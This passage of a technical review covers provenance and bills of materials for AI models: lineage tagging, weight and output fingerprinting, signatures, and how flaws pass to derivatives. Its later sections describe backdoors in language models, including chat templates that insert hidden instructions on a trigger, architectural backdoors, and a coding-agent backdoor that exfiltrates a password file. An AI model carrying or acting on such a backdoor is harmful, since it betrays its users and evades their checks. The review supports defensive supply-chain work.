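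Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects changes to the files. Their security evaluation goes through types of attack and countermeasures, and doesn't give a detection rate. For changes to a finished file, that is good enough, because any change produces a different hash. Several other deceptions remain possible:

- A developer can upload a dataset with harmful examples in the correct format. The platform will hash it, train on it and sign the result.
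- The uploaded base model may already contain a hidden trigger. Its hash identifies the file but doesn't show who made it or whether it is safe.
- An attacker who steals the signing key, or breaks out of the container, can produce false records with valid signatures.

Careless publishers can also make an accurate record useless. If the medical software firm re-saves its model in another format before release, the published file's hash won't match the recorded one. The hobbyist's quantized copy would need its own record, and the platform can't yet link several records into a chain.

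The ban on custom code makes the record trustworthy, but it also rules out most of the models in this story. The prototype supports only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) with the TensorFlow framework, on tables and images, so it couldn't have trained NotesBot-7B. Other projects rely on security hardware. One, AICert, supports fine-tuning and ties the settings, dataset hashes and resulting weights to measurements by a security chip. However, it writes its proof in its own format, so a scanner built for CycloneDX or SPDX can't read it.

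A user can also record a model when running it. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, capture a SHA-256 hash of the model inside the container that runs the analysis. A hospital could do this without the publisher's help. The researchers also report a precision of 96.2% in matching vulnerabilities, but their program looks up only the software dependencies in vulnerability databases, so the figure doesn't measure how well it would find a record about the model.

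### Collecting facts from a development tool

*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on MLflow, in which many companies already log their training runs. AIGen takes settings, results and version numbers from MLflow, and can add information from GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face. If the preferred source has no value for a field, AIGen tries the next one. A language model reads the code and documentation and writes the descriptive fields. The tool produces an SPDX 3.0 document.

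Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects after adding MLflow to the projects' training scripts. They ran a small DeepSeek model locally to write the text, then rated the 124 fields by hand. They rated 59% "Perfect" and 32% "Good" (only minor details missing), which leaves about 11 fields with serious omissions or factual errors. Fields copied from MLflow and Kaggle, such as settings and performance figures, were consistently perfect. Fields written by the language model were worse, occasionally containing invented details. The model also had trouble describing limitations, because the project files often didn't mention them.

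This is encouraging for identification, since a program can copy facts such as a version or a hash. But AIGen relies on what the training script logged. If a developer changes the dataset and forgets to change its name in the script, the document will look correct but name the wrong dataset. Filling gaps from a second source could also mix facts about different revisions. AIGen checks the finished document against the SPDX rules, but if required fields are missing, it only logs them and continues. It doesn't sign the document, so a later reader can't tell whether someone has edited it.

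### A measurement of 97,940 documents

The largest test of completeness used OWASP's generator. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, started from 2,942,466 public model records on Hugging Face. They kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, generated a bill of materials for each and used the generator's own score:

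```
score = penalty × sum over categories of
        (fields present ÷ fields in category × points available)
```

The penalty factor lowers the score by 10% if two or three critical fields are missing and by 20% if four or more are missing. Five or more missing "important" fields lower it by another 5%.

| Category | Points available | Average share earned | Lowest share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
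| Required CycloneDX fields | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 71.5% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 6% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 50% |

A document with the lowest share in every category earns 20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1 points. The 5% penalty reduces this to 46.6, the lowest score in the sample. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Half of the documents scored between 50.9 and 58.1, so most models' scores differed little.

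| Field | Share of documents that have it |
|---|---|
| Model name, type, version and purl | 100% |
| Supplier, main purpose, website, download location | 99.99% |
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Type of tokenizer | 61.7% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 58.7% |
| Training or other datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.4% |
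| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training | 0% |

Nearly every document had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. For most fields, the study checked only whether they were filled in, so the figures in the other rows may also include placeholder text.

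Models with some kinds of documentation tend to have others. Technical limitations were listed for 49% of models with both a paper and a declared dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither.

Some of the results reflect the tool more than the publishers. Erfan and colleagues excluded documents that failed a basic format check, so it isn't surprising that the rest had all the required fields. It is hard to believe that none of the 97,940 publishers described an intended use. The generator may not extract that field, and the researchers acknowledge that its extraction logic could affect the results. They inspected 100 documents by hand to check that they had copied the scores correctly, but did not look for information the generator had missed.

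An obscure merge like Harbor-7B might never reach the sample's threshold of 100 downloads, and its page may well contain less information than those in the sample.

### Why a high score doesn't mean a match

To match a model with a vulnerability record, a tool needs an identifier, an exact version and preferably a file hash. To find flaws that came from another model, it also needs the parent. The study gives a mixed picture of these fields:

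| What a matching tool needs | Result in the study |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A purl in every document |
| Version | Filled in every document; the study doesn't measure whether it fixes the exact files |
| File hash | Not among the reported fields |
| Parent model | Not among the reported fields |

The purl result is encouraging, but it is mostly due to the tool, which can build a purl from the repository name. The version result is less informative because the field counts as filled whether it contains a label such as "1.0.0" or a commit hash.

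The last two rows suggest that a publisher gains no points by supplying hashes and parents, though they don't show that the documents lack them. The score varies mostly with the model card, whose correlation with the total is 0.888 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Publishers who want a higher score therefore have reason to write about datasets and limitations, which helps people choose a model but does little to help a scanner identify one.

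Consider two possible documents for NotesBot-7B-4bit:

| Field | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| purl | `pkg:huggingface/hobbyist/NotesBot-7B-4bit` | The same, with `@8c1f05ae` |
| Version | 1.0.0 | `8c1f05ae` |
| Hash of the weight file | None | `d7723b90` |
| Parent | None | NotesBot-7B, revision `40be9d17` |
| Licence, datasets, limitations, paper | All filled in | All empty |

Document A would get the higher score. But if a CNA lists revision `8c1f05ae` as affected, a scanner can confirm the match only with Document B. If the record concerns NotesBot-7B, nothing in Document A would lead a scanner to check the hobbyist's model.

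In the study, 269 models reached the top score of 68.7, and many of them were quantized or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Users of such a copy need to know its parent model more than they need a long model card.

OWASP could improve this without asking publishers for anything new. A generator could copy the SHA-256 hashes from Hugging Face's pointer files without downloading the weights. Erfan and colleagues also collected commit hashes and, where available, base-model information through Hugging Face's API. Publishers may name the wrong base model, but a generator could still include the name and label it as the publisher's claim.

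Some commercial products already emphasise identification more. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* lists 13 standard fields, including a purl and a version ID that can't change. The version ID may be a semantic version or a hash of the weights, but only the hash would help a user recognise the same weights outside JFrog's registry.

### What official guidance asks for

Two official documents from 2026 set out minimum contents for bills of materials, and neither is binding. The first, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), appeared in May and applies specifically to AI. Its English title is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries produced it, led by Germany's BSI and Italy's ACN. France's agency, ANSSI, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM)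 for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects changes as AI develops.

The second document, from July, is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner agencies. It covers all software, including AI software, but adds no elements specific to AI. CISA refers readers to the G7 document for those.

| Information | G7, May 2026 | CISA, July 2026 |
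|---|---|---|
| Identifier | At least one, such as a purl or CPE name | The same |
| Version | Yes, or a statement that it is unknown | The same |
| Hash | Yes, for example of the weights | Yes, of the "executable component artifact" |
| Parent model | An example under "Model description" | No element for it |
| Datasets | Separate elements, including an identifier and a hash | No element for them |

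Both documents therefore call for a hash, but CISA's wording doesn't clearly cover model weights. Weights are not executable in the usual sense, and CISA allows authors to leave out files that aren't code, so a publisher could follow the July document and list only the software around a model. The G7 group avoids this problem by naming the weights as something to hash.

Neither document has a separate element for the parent model. The G7 group's model description covers capabilities, limitations and lineage, with the model used for fine-tuning as an example of lineage. A publisher could satisfy this with a sentence that no scanner can interpret. An author could more usefully record that NotesBot-7B comes from Base-7B under the G7 document's relationships between components, which include one component being "largely derived" from another. The group's examples of this relationship are copied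 and modified software, and it doesn't explicitly mention models there.

CISA defines the relationship more narrowly, as one component needing another to operate. An adapter's author would therefore have to list the base model, which the adapter needs to run. NotesBot-7B runs without Base-7B, so its author wouldn't have to list Base-7B.

That omission conflicts with another of CISA's aims, which is for recipients to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if their bill of materials doesn't list the affected component. A hospital that runs NotesBot-7B-4bit might receive a bill of materials that meets all of CISA's minimum elements but doesn't mention Base-7B. When a record of the tokenizer flaw in Base-7B appears, the hospital would conclude that it is safe, although its model has the same tokenizer.

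## Establishing which model a model was made from

The hospital would have caught the tokenizer flaw if it had known its model comes from Base-7B. When a bill of materials doesn't list the parent, the hospital can check what the publisher declared on the model's page. If that declaration is missing or doubtful, the hospital can compare the model's weights with those of likely parents. If the model is hosted, the hospital can compare only the models' answers.

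### The base_model tag

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent in the metadata at the top of the model card. The hobbyist could write:

```yaml
base_model: medfirm/NotesBot-7B
base_model_relation: quantized
```

A merge has a list of parents. Suppose the unrelated model that went into Harbor-7B is called Pier-7B:

```yaml
base_model:
- ExampleLab/Base-7B
- pierlab/Pier-7B
```

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four relations a model can have to a base model: `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` and `merge`. Hugging Face infers the relation unless the publisher sets it. For quantized versions, it recommends a separate repository with a tag that points back to the original model.

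The tag holds the name of a repository and has no field for a revision. Suppose ExampleLab introduced a flaw into Base-7B in March, and the medical software firm uploaded NotesBot-7B in May. The firm can't have used a revision from June, but it may have downloaded Base-7B either before or after the flaw was introduced, and the tag would be the same.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) and found 191,072 declared links between a fine-tune and its parent, about one for every ten models. Declared merges were much rarer. A blank parent field can mean either that someone trained the model from scratch or that nobody recorded its parent, and the field alone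 doesn't show which.

Of the 33,870 models that tags named as the source of another model, 1,612 no longer existed when Horwitz and colleagues checked. One deleted model, `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`, accounted for 3,038 broken references. If an attacker can register the name of a deleted account, a tag naming one of that account's models could later lead to a malicious model.

Other tags are wrong. Horwitz and colleagues found models wrongly labeled "quantized" and quantized models without the label, and they recommend checking the number format of the weights instead. Both studies largely assume that the named parents are correct, so neither shows how often a tag names the wrong one. False claims of origin do occur. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that in 2024 outsiders showed that much of a project called Llama3-V was a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

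A model's configuration file may also contain the parent's name. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that searching both the configuration file and the tag produced a name for 93.46% of the models in its dataset. That is far better than 30%, but the study treats these names only as candidates to check. The setting can hold whatever location the developer loaded the parent from, such as a folder on their own computer, which is of no use to anyone else.

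### Building a family tree from the weights

Two models trained separately start from different random weights and end up with unrelated ones, even if their design and training data are the same. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Very similar weights are therefore strong evidence of a common origin.

Horwitz and colleagues measure the distance between models i and j by subtracting one set of weights from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up:

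```
D(i, j) = ‖w_i − w_j‖²
```

Real models have billions of weights, but three are enough to show the idea:

| Model | Weights | Distance from Base-7B | Distance from NotesBot-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-7B | 5.0, 2.0, 8.0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| NotesBot-7B | 5.4, 2.1, 7.7 | 0.26 | 0 |
| NotesBot-7B-4bit | 5.5, 2.0, 7.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Pier-7B | 1.0, 7.0, 3.0 | 66 | 65.46 |

The first three models are clearly related, and the quantized copy is closer to NotesBot than to Base-7B. But distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether Base-7B or NotesBot came first. For that, the method relies mainly on upload dates. In 99.73% of the documented pairs on Hugging Face, the parent has the earlier date.

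The full procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Measure the distances between all the models and group close ones into families.
2. Sort each family by upload date and treat the earliest model as its root.
3. Rule out exact duplicates and quantized copies as parents. On Hugging Face, 99.41% of quantized models have no recorded children.
4. Take the remaining models in order of date. If a model's parents are already known, as they often are for merges, use them.
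5. Otherwise, find the model's five nearest neighbours by weight distance. If some are clearly closer than others, choose the nearest earlier model as the parent.
6. If all five are about equally close, check whether the distances increase with the time between uploads. If they do, the models are probably successive stages of one training run, and the parent is the nearest earlier model. If they don't, the models are probably siblings that someone trained with different settings, and the parent is the oldest of the neighbours.

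Applied to the ExampleLab family, the procedure makes Base-7B the root, NotesBot its child and the quantized copy its grandchild.

The researchers tested the procedure on three real families and compared it with an earlier method, MoTHer. MoTHer infers direction from the statistical distribution of the weights and assumes that every model has one parent.

| Family | Correct parents, dates and rules | Correct parents, MoTHer |
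|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.87% | 32.81% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.44% | 19.32% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85.10% | 50.51% |

Without the rule about quantized copies, accuracy on the Llama family fell to 36.59%, because a quantized copy is almost as close to the original's children as the original is. The comparison takes little compute, since 100 neurons from each model are usually enough. However, the "correct" parents in this test came from `base_model` tags, so the percentages partly measure agreement with what publishers reported.

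Upload dates may not show which model came first. If ExampleLab deleted Base-7B and uploaded it again next year, NotesBot would appear to be the older model. Laufer and colleagues point out that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every existing model that date. The dates therefore can't be used to order models uploaded before then.

### Weights that someone has rearranged or cut

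A publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can change its weights without changing what it does. For example, suppose a tiny network has two neurons. The first multiplies its input by 2 and its output by 5, and the second multiplies its input by 3 and its output by 7. For an input of 1, and ignoring other operations, the result is 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. Swapping the neurons gives 3 × 7 + 2 × 5, which is also 31. But a tool that compares the weights position by position will compare 2, 3, 5, 7 with 3, 2, 7, 5 and report a squared distance of 10, even though both networks compute the same result.

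*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) avoids this by comparing products of weights, such as the 31 above, which stay the same when the neurons are reordered. In a real model, each product is a large table of numbers. Part of that table is similar in all trained models of this type, related or not, so the method subtracts that part and compares the rest, block by block. It reports a relationship if the average similarity is higher than for any of a set of independently trained models.

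In tests on small models, the method separated every descendant from every unrelated model. The descendants included fine-tunes, 6-bit copies and pruned models with up to 70% of their weights removed. The method also correctly sorted ten public models into three relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated ones. Like plain distance, the score is the same in both directions, so it can't identify which model is the parent. The two models must also have the same number of layers and the same width.

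The block-by-block scores help when somebody has retrained only part of a model, because the untouched blocks still match the original. Comparison is harder when whole layers have been added or removed. Bin Adil and Aamir tried their tool on SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. The tool reported the mismatch in layers and found no parent.

That tool, modelDNA, is closer to what a hospital or a CNA could use. For a model with seven billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and compares this sample with a database of well-known base models. In a test on models with documented parents, it identified the right parent for all 13 scored models and did not flag any of 107 unrelated pairs as related. The test included too few models to rule out occasional errors.

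Even a correct match may be too vague for a vulnerability record. A fine-tune of Mistral-7B can match versions 0.1 and 0.3 about equally well, and modelDNA then reports a tie. Revisions of one repository can be even harder to separate. If ExampleLab's June revision changed only the tokenizer, its weights are identical to March's, and no comparison of weights can show which revision the firm started from. A 4-bit copy and a lightly fine-tuned model can also look alike, because rounding changes the weights about as much as light training does.

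Adapters need a different approach because an adapter file contains none of the base model's weights. The declared parent is usually the best evidence unless somebody has merged the adapter into its base.

### A merge with two parents

A family tree that gives each model only one parent can't fully describe a model made by mixing two others. Suppose the anonymous account made Harbor-7B from 70% Base-7B and 30% Pier-7B and declared neither. With the weights from the earlier example, Harbor's weights would be 3.8, 3.5 and 6.5. Its distance is 5.94 from Base-7B and 32.34 from Pier, so a method that picks the nearest model would choose Base-7B and leave out Pier. If Pier contained a hidden trigger, someone using the resulting tree to trace Pier's descendants would not find Harbor.

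Bin Adil and Aamir instead look for the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces the merged model. Most merging methods combine the weights almost linearly, so the shares can be worked backwards. The shares must add up to 1. For two candidates, Pier's share β is the number that makes the two sides of this equation as close as possible:

```
Harbor − Base ≈ β × (Pier − Base)
```

The left side is −1.2, 1.5, −1.5, which is exactly 0.3 times the difference between Pier and Base-7B (−4, 5, −5). Pier's share is therefore 0.3, and Base-7B's is 0.7.

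Requiring the shares to add up to 1 is especially useful when the parents are fine-tunes of the same base. Their full weights are nearly identical, so many mixtures would fit about equally well. Subtracting the base leaves only the changes from each fine-tuning run, which usually differ enough to tell the parents apart.

The method worked well on merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B combines three parents in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For another merge, whose proportions vary from layer to layer, the method's estimates closely matched the published curves.

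The result depends on the list of candidates. Suppose an analyst has never heard of Pier and tries to model Harbor as a mixture of Base-7B and NotesBot. The best fit gives NotesBot a share of 46%, although it had no part in the merge. The analyst can suspect a mistake because adding NotesBot removes less than 1% of the squared error left by Base-7B alone. modelDNA reports a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. This rule prevents many false claims, but it also led the tool to label Monarch-7B "ambiguous" even though it got the shares right.

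The equation doesn't show which model was made from the others either. Base-7B can be written as 143% of Harbor minus 43% of Pier, and the fit is just as exact. A negative share suggests that the analyst has mistaken a parent for the merge, but some people subtract one model from another on purpose. The analyst has to settle the matter using upload dates or the publisher's own account.

### Comparing answers when the weights are hidden

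HostCo runs the hobbyist's model under the name `notes-fast`, and its customers can't download the weights. The tests for silent changes in one endpoint compare a service with an earlier version of the same service. To investigate the model's origin, a customer has to compare the service with other models.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same prompts to the service and a suspected parent and count how often both choose the same next token. The prompts are random and avoid phrases with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". If T is the number of prompts, the similarity is:

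```
μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) ÷ T
```

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester sets a baseline by measuring the service's similarity to several control models that are clearly not its ancestors. The suspected parent's similarity to the service must exceed that of every control by more than chance would explain.

Suppose `notes-fast` agrees with Base-7B on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with three controls on 430, 410 and 380. For the closest control, the standard test for two proportions gives:

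```
z = (0.520 − 0.430) ÷ √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 ÷ 1000) ≈ 4.0
```

Here 0.475 is the average of the two proportions. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in Base-7B's favour would occur about three times in 100,000. The test uses a stricter limit than the usual 5% for some comparisons, because each extra control is another opportunity for a chance result. All three comparisons pass easily, so the customer can conclude that `notes-fast` is unusually similar to Base-7B. If Base-7B had matched on only 450 prompts, z would have been about 0.9, and the test would have been inconclusive.

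Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the real relationships. Choosing more informative prompts cut the number needed to about 500. Using more prompts finds more real parents but also more false ones, because the test begins to detect weak similarities between unrelated models. Poor controls produce even more false parents. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the parents the test identified in the more varied of two test collections were correct.

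These results don't carry over well to chat services. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) repeated the test on models that received prompts in their usual format. Chat models normally wrap a user's text in extra instructions, which changes the first token of the reply. The table gives the chance that each test scores a related pair above an unrelated one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

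| Prompt format | 2025 test | Stemma |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's usual format | 0.556 | 0.967 |
| Raw text for every model | 0.988 | 0.965 |

Stemma uses multiple-choice questions. The tester first uses the suspected parent's weights to find 40 questions that the parent consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model usually doesn't. Right answers are of little use, since any good model may give them. The tester then puts each question to the service with the options in four different orders and counts how often the service makes the same mistake as the suspected parent.

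Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs when its threshold was set to flag 1% of unrelated ones. That is impressive for checking one suspected pair but less so for searching many models. Suppose a CNA checks 1,000 hosted models for descent from Base-7B, and 20 are descendants. The CNA can expect to find about 18 of them, along with about 10 false matches, so more than a third of its list would be wrong.

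Neither method is claimed to detect a provider that deliberately disguises its model's answers. A positive result also doesn't show which of two models was made from the other, or whether both were made from a third.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, recover the direction from the probabilities that a model assigns to given text. Fine-tuning makes the training examples more probable, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase. If S is a model's average log probability per token, the change from model f to model m on a set of examples is:

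```
δ(f → m) = average of (S_m − S_f)
```

Imagine that a hospital fine-tunes NotesBot again, on discharge letters. The values of S might be:

| Model | Clinical notes | Discharge letters |
|---|---|---|
| Base-7B | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| NotesBot-7B | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| The hospital's model | −1.2 | −1.3 |

NotesBot improves on Base-7B only at clinical notes, and the hospital's model improves on NotesBot only at letters. The hospital's model improves on Base-7B at both, which suggests that there was a step in between. The changes are negative in the opposite direction. The method scores every possible parent-child pair in this way and picks the tree with the highest total.

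The method identified the right parent for 74% of models when the researchers used the actual training examples, compared with about 17% for random guessing in trees of seven models. But the tester has to know what the models were trained on, and the collection must include every intermediate model. The method doesn't cover merged models. It also needs the probabilities a model assigns to text that the tester supplies, and many hosted services don't return them.

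### Distillation is not descent

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student may learn to behave like the teacher without receiving any of its weights. If a competitor trained a new model, Quay-7B, from scratch on a million answers from base-latest, Quay-7B might answer many questions as Base-7B does, but it wouldn't be a derivative.

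Comparing weights will correctly find no relationship. Thakur and Khoury included distilled students in their tests, and all of them scored like unrelated models. Comparing answers may wrongly suggest that Quay was built from the weights of the model it imitates, depending on the models and on where the tester sets the threshold.

Developers made many "distilled" models on Hugging Face by training an existing model on the answers of a different teacher model. Zhang and colleagues' collection includes one called `mistral7b-distilled-from-deepseek-r1-qwen32b`. Its weights come from Mistral-7B, and the researchers place it in the Mistral family. Someone who searched by name for descendants of DeepSeek-R1 would find this model and might wrongly conclude that it contains R1's weights.

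A lineage record should list the source of the weights separately from the source of the training answers. A publisher can use the `base_model` tag to name Mistral-7B as the parent, but none of the tag's four relations covers a model whose answers were used for training. The publisher can link the training dataset in another field, but readers then have to find out who or what wrote its answers.

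### What a signature proves

Publishers can also sign a model's files. The Open Source Security Foundation maintains a free tool for signing models of any size and format. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool first makes a manifest, which lists the model's files and their hashes. The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key or through Sigstore, a service that can tie a signature to an identity such as an email address.

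IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. IBM's *signature verification* tells users to download all the files, make sure they haven't added, removed or changed any, and check that the signature belongs to `granite.preview@ibm.com`.

If ExampleLab signs Base-7B in this way, a hospital can detect a tampered copy or an impostor that has taken over ExampleLab's old account name. But the signature doesn't show how ExampleLab made the weights. The account behind Harbor-7B could also sign its files, and a valid signature wouldn't reveal that the model is a merge.

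A signature can protect a statement about parentage without making it true. If the manifest includes the model card, the signature covers the `base_model` tag. Suppose Harbor was made from Pier, but the account tags it only as a fine-tune of Base-7B. The signature makes it harder for the account to deny that claim later, but it doesn't help a user looking for Pier's descendants to find Harbor.

In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif argues that Sigstore covers finished files but not the origin of the training data, and that CycloneDX and SPDX can describe lineage but don't verify it cryptographically. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes trusted provenance for machine learning workflows as a future step, and OpenSSF is working on ways to include the model version and training data sources in the signed information.

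To prove which models a model was made from, someone has to sign a record of how it was made, as the AIBoMGen prototype does for training. For Harbor, the record would contain the hashes of both parent models, the merging program, the 70/30 recipe and the hash of the result. If ExampleLab and Pier's developer have signed their models, a user can match the two input hashes to those signatures and learn exactly which files were merged, which a `base_model` tag can't show.

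The user would still have to trust whoever signed the record, unless they can repeat the process that made the model. Repeating a merge is often practical because combining two sets of weights takes far less computing power than training. Anyone with both parents and the full recipe can run the merge again and compare the result with Harbor's weights. The same check works for the hobbyist's quantized copy if the hobbyist publishes the program and its settings. For NotesBot-7B, the check would require the firm's clinical notes, which the firm can't share.

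## Which flaws pass from a model to its derivatives

To decide whether a derivative has its parent's flaw, someone has to find out which part of the parent is flawed and what each later step did to that part. Knowing that NotesBot-7B comes from Base-7B isn't enough, because the medical firm may have kept the tokenizer and changed every weight, and the hobbyist then put those weights in a different kind of file. Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,765 of their flagged models have a named parent, but only 57 of those models have a parent that is also flagged. Some of the other parents may have unnoticed flaws, but inheritance doesn't explain every flag.

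### Code in the model file

*DITTO* (2026) calls formats like pickle code-based because their files contain instructions for rebuilding the model. It contrasts them with data-based formats such as safetensors and GGUF, a single-file format popular for quantized models.

Suppose someone hides malicious code in a pickle file of Base-7B, and the medical firm loads that file to train NotesBot-7B. Loading the file runs the code on the firm's computer. When the firm saves its new weights, the new file normally won't contain the code, because the code was stored in the old file separately from the weights. A scan of NotesBot-7B will then find nothing, but the firm still has to check what the code did to its computer.

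Derivatives can also inherit the unsafe format, as some fine-tunes of lxyuan/distilbert-student did. That makes them riskier to load from an untrusted source, but it doesn't mean they contain malicious code.

Converting a model to safetensors creates a new file without the code, but the original pickle file still contains it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that publishers often keep the old file next to the converted one. In March 2025, about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files.

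Researchers disagree about which formats are safe. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) lists eight formats and marks only safetensors as safe. It lists ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, as unsafe because ONNX metadata can hold a payload, although the attacker must also trick the victim into running that payload. Kellas and colleagues accept that attackers could abuse ONNX in some settings but know of no real attacks. If the flaw is in a pickle file, converting the model to safetensors or ONNX should be enough to remove it.

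A safe format can't remove harmful behaviour from the weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safetensors and file scanners deal only with code that runs during loading.

### Configuration files, chat templates and tokenizers

People who make derivatives often copy the small files that come with a model, along with any flaws in them. Base-7B's faulty tokenizer reached the hospital this way. Comparing hashes is usually enough to confirm that a file was copied.

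Chat templates are easier to overlook. A chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects, and it runs every time someone uses the model. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and tested malicious templates that add hidden instructions when a certain phrase appears. Across 18 models from seven families, average accuracy on questions containing the phrase fell from 90% to 15%, with no measurable change on other questions. Hugging Face's security scans didn't flag the files.

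If the hobbyist's copy of NotesBot had such a template, comparing it with the firm's template would reveal the difference, since templates are readable text, but comparing the two models' weights would not. Fogel and colleagues suggest checking a downloaded template against the original publisher's version, but they warn that a difference alone doesn't prove an attack, because many organisations customise templates for good reasons.

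A vulnerability record could also include a hash of the chat template, since one hash could match many copies whose weights differ. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates.

Updating the software that runs a model doesn't fix a malicious template. CVE-2024-34359 concerns a flaw in llama-cpp-python that let a template run arbitrary code on the user's machine. The library's developers fixed the flaw by restricting what templates can do. But a template that only inserts text uses ordinary features, so it still works in the patched release.

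According to *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025), attackers can also change a setting in a configuration file so that a program fetches a model from another repository. If a developer copies that file into a derivative, the derivative inherits the redirection, even if all its other files are sound.

Replacing a file removes its flaw but can bring in a new one. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) examines what happens when developers give a model another model's tokenizer. An attacker can prepare the donor model so that it passes checks run on it and causes trouble only in the model that receives the tokenizer. In one case, the receiving model answered an ordinary question by repeating a single token 256 times. If the medical firm replaced ExampleLab's tokenizer, it would avoid the flaw in Base-7B but would still have to test the new combination.

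### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can build a backdoor into a model's architecture by adding operations that detect a trigger in the input and override the normal result. Training changes the weights but leaves these operations in place.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether backdoors in image models survive retraining from random weights. Some of the models had a backdoor in their weights, and others had one in their architecture. The researchers replaced all the weights with random ones and trained each model again on photographs of faces. This removed the backdoors in the weights, but the one in the architecture still reduced the model's accuracy to the level of guessing whenever the trigger appeared. A model can therefore inherit a flaw from a parent without sharing any of its learned weights, and comparing the two models' weights would not show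 that they are related.

The same contrast appears with ordinary fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) added a backdoor to a small image model that detects people, so that it would miss them when the picture had a red square in the corner.

| Model | Success of the trigger before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the architecture | 100% | 100% |
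| Backdoor in the weights | 73.8% | 35.7% |

The last figure amounts to complete removal, because the trigger also appeared to work on 36.2% of pictures with a model that had no backdoor. The architectural backdoor also survived conversion to ONNX and NVIDIA's TensorRT format. HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for such backdoors, ran the test on only one small model. Its *Agentic ShadowLogic* reports similar persistence in larger image models and in the language model Phi-3.

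Some conversions should remove an architectural backdoor. A safetensors file can't store an architecture, so a user who runs the weights with a clean implementation doesn't get the backdoor's added operations, but one who uses the publisher's model code instead does.

### Backdoors in the weights

Whether a backdoor in the weights survives depends on how the attacker made it and how the next developer changed the model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into three Qwen coding models. A specific comment in code made the model try to send a password file to an attacker. Before further training, the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs.

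The researchers then acted as an innocent developer would, fine-tuning the models on 5,000 harmless examples and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. They also tested a backdoor that the attacker had hardened against later training.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
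|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

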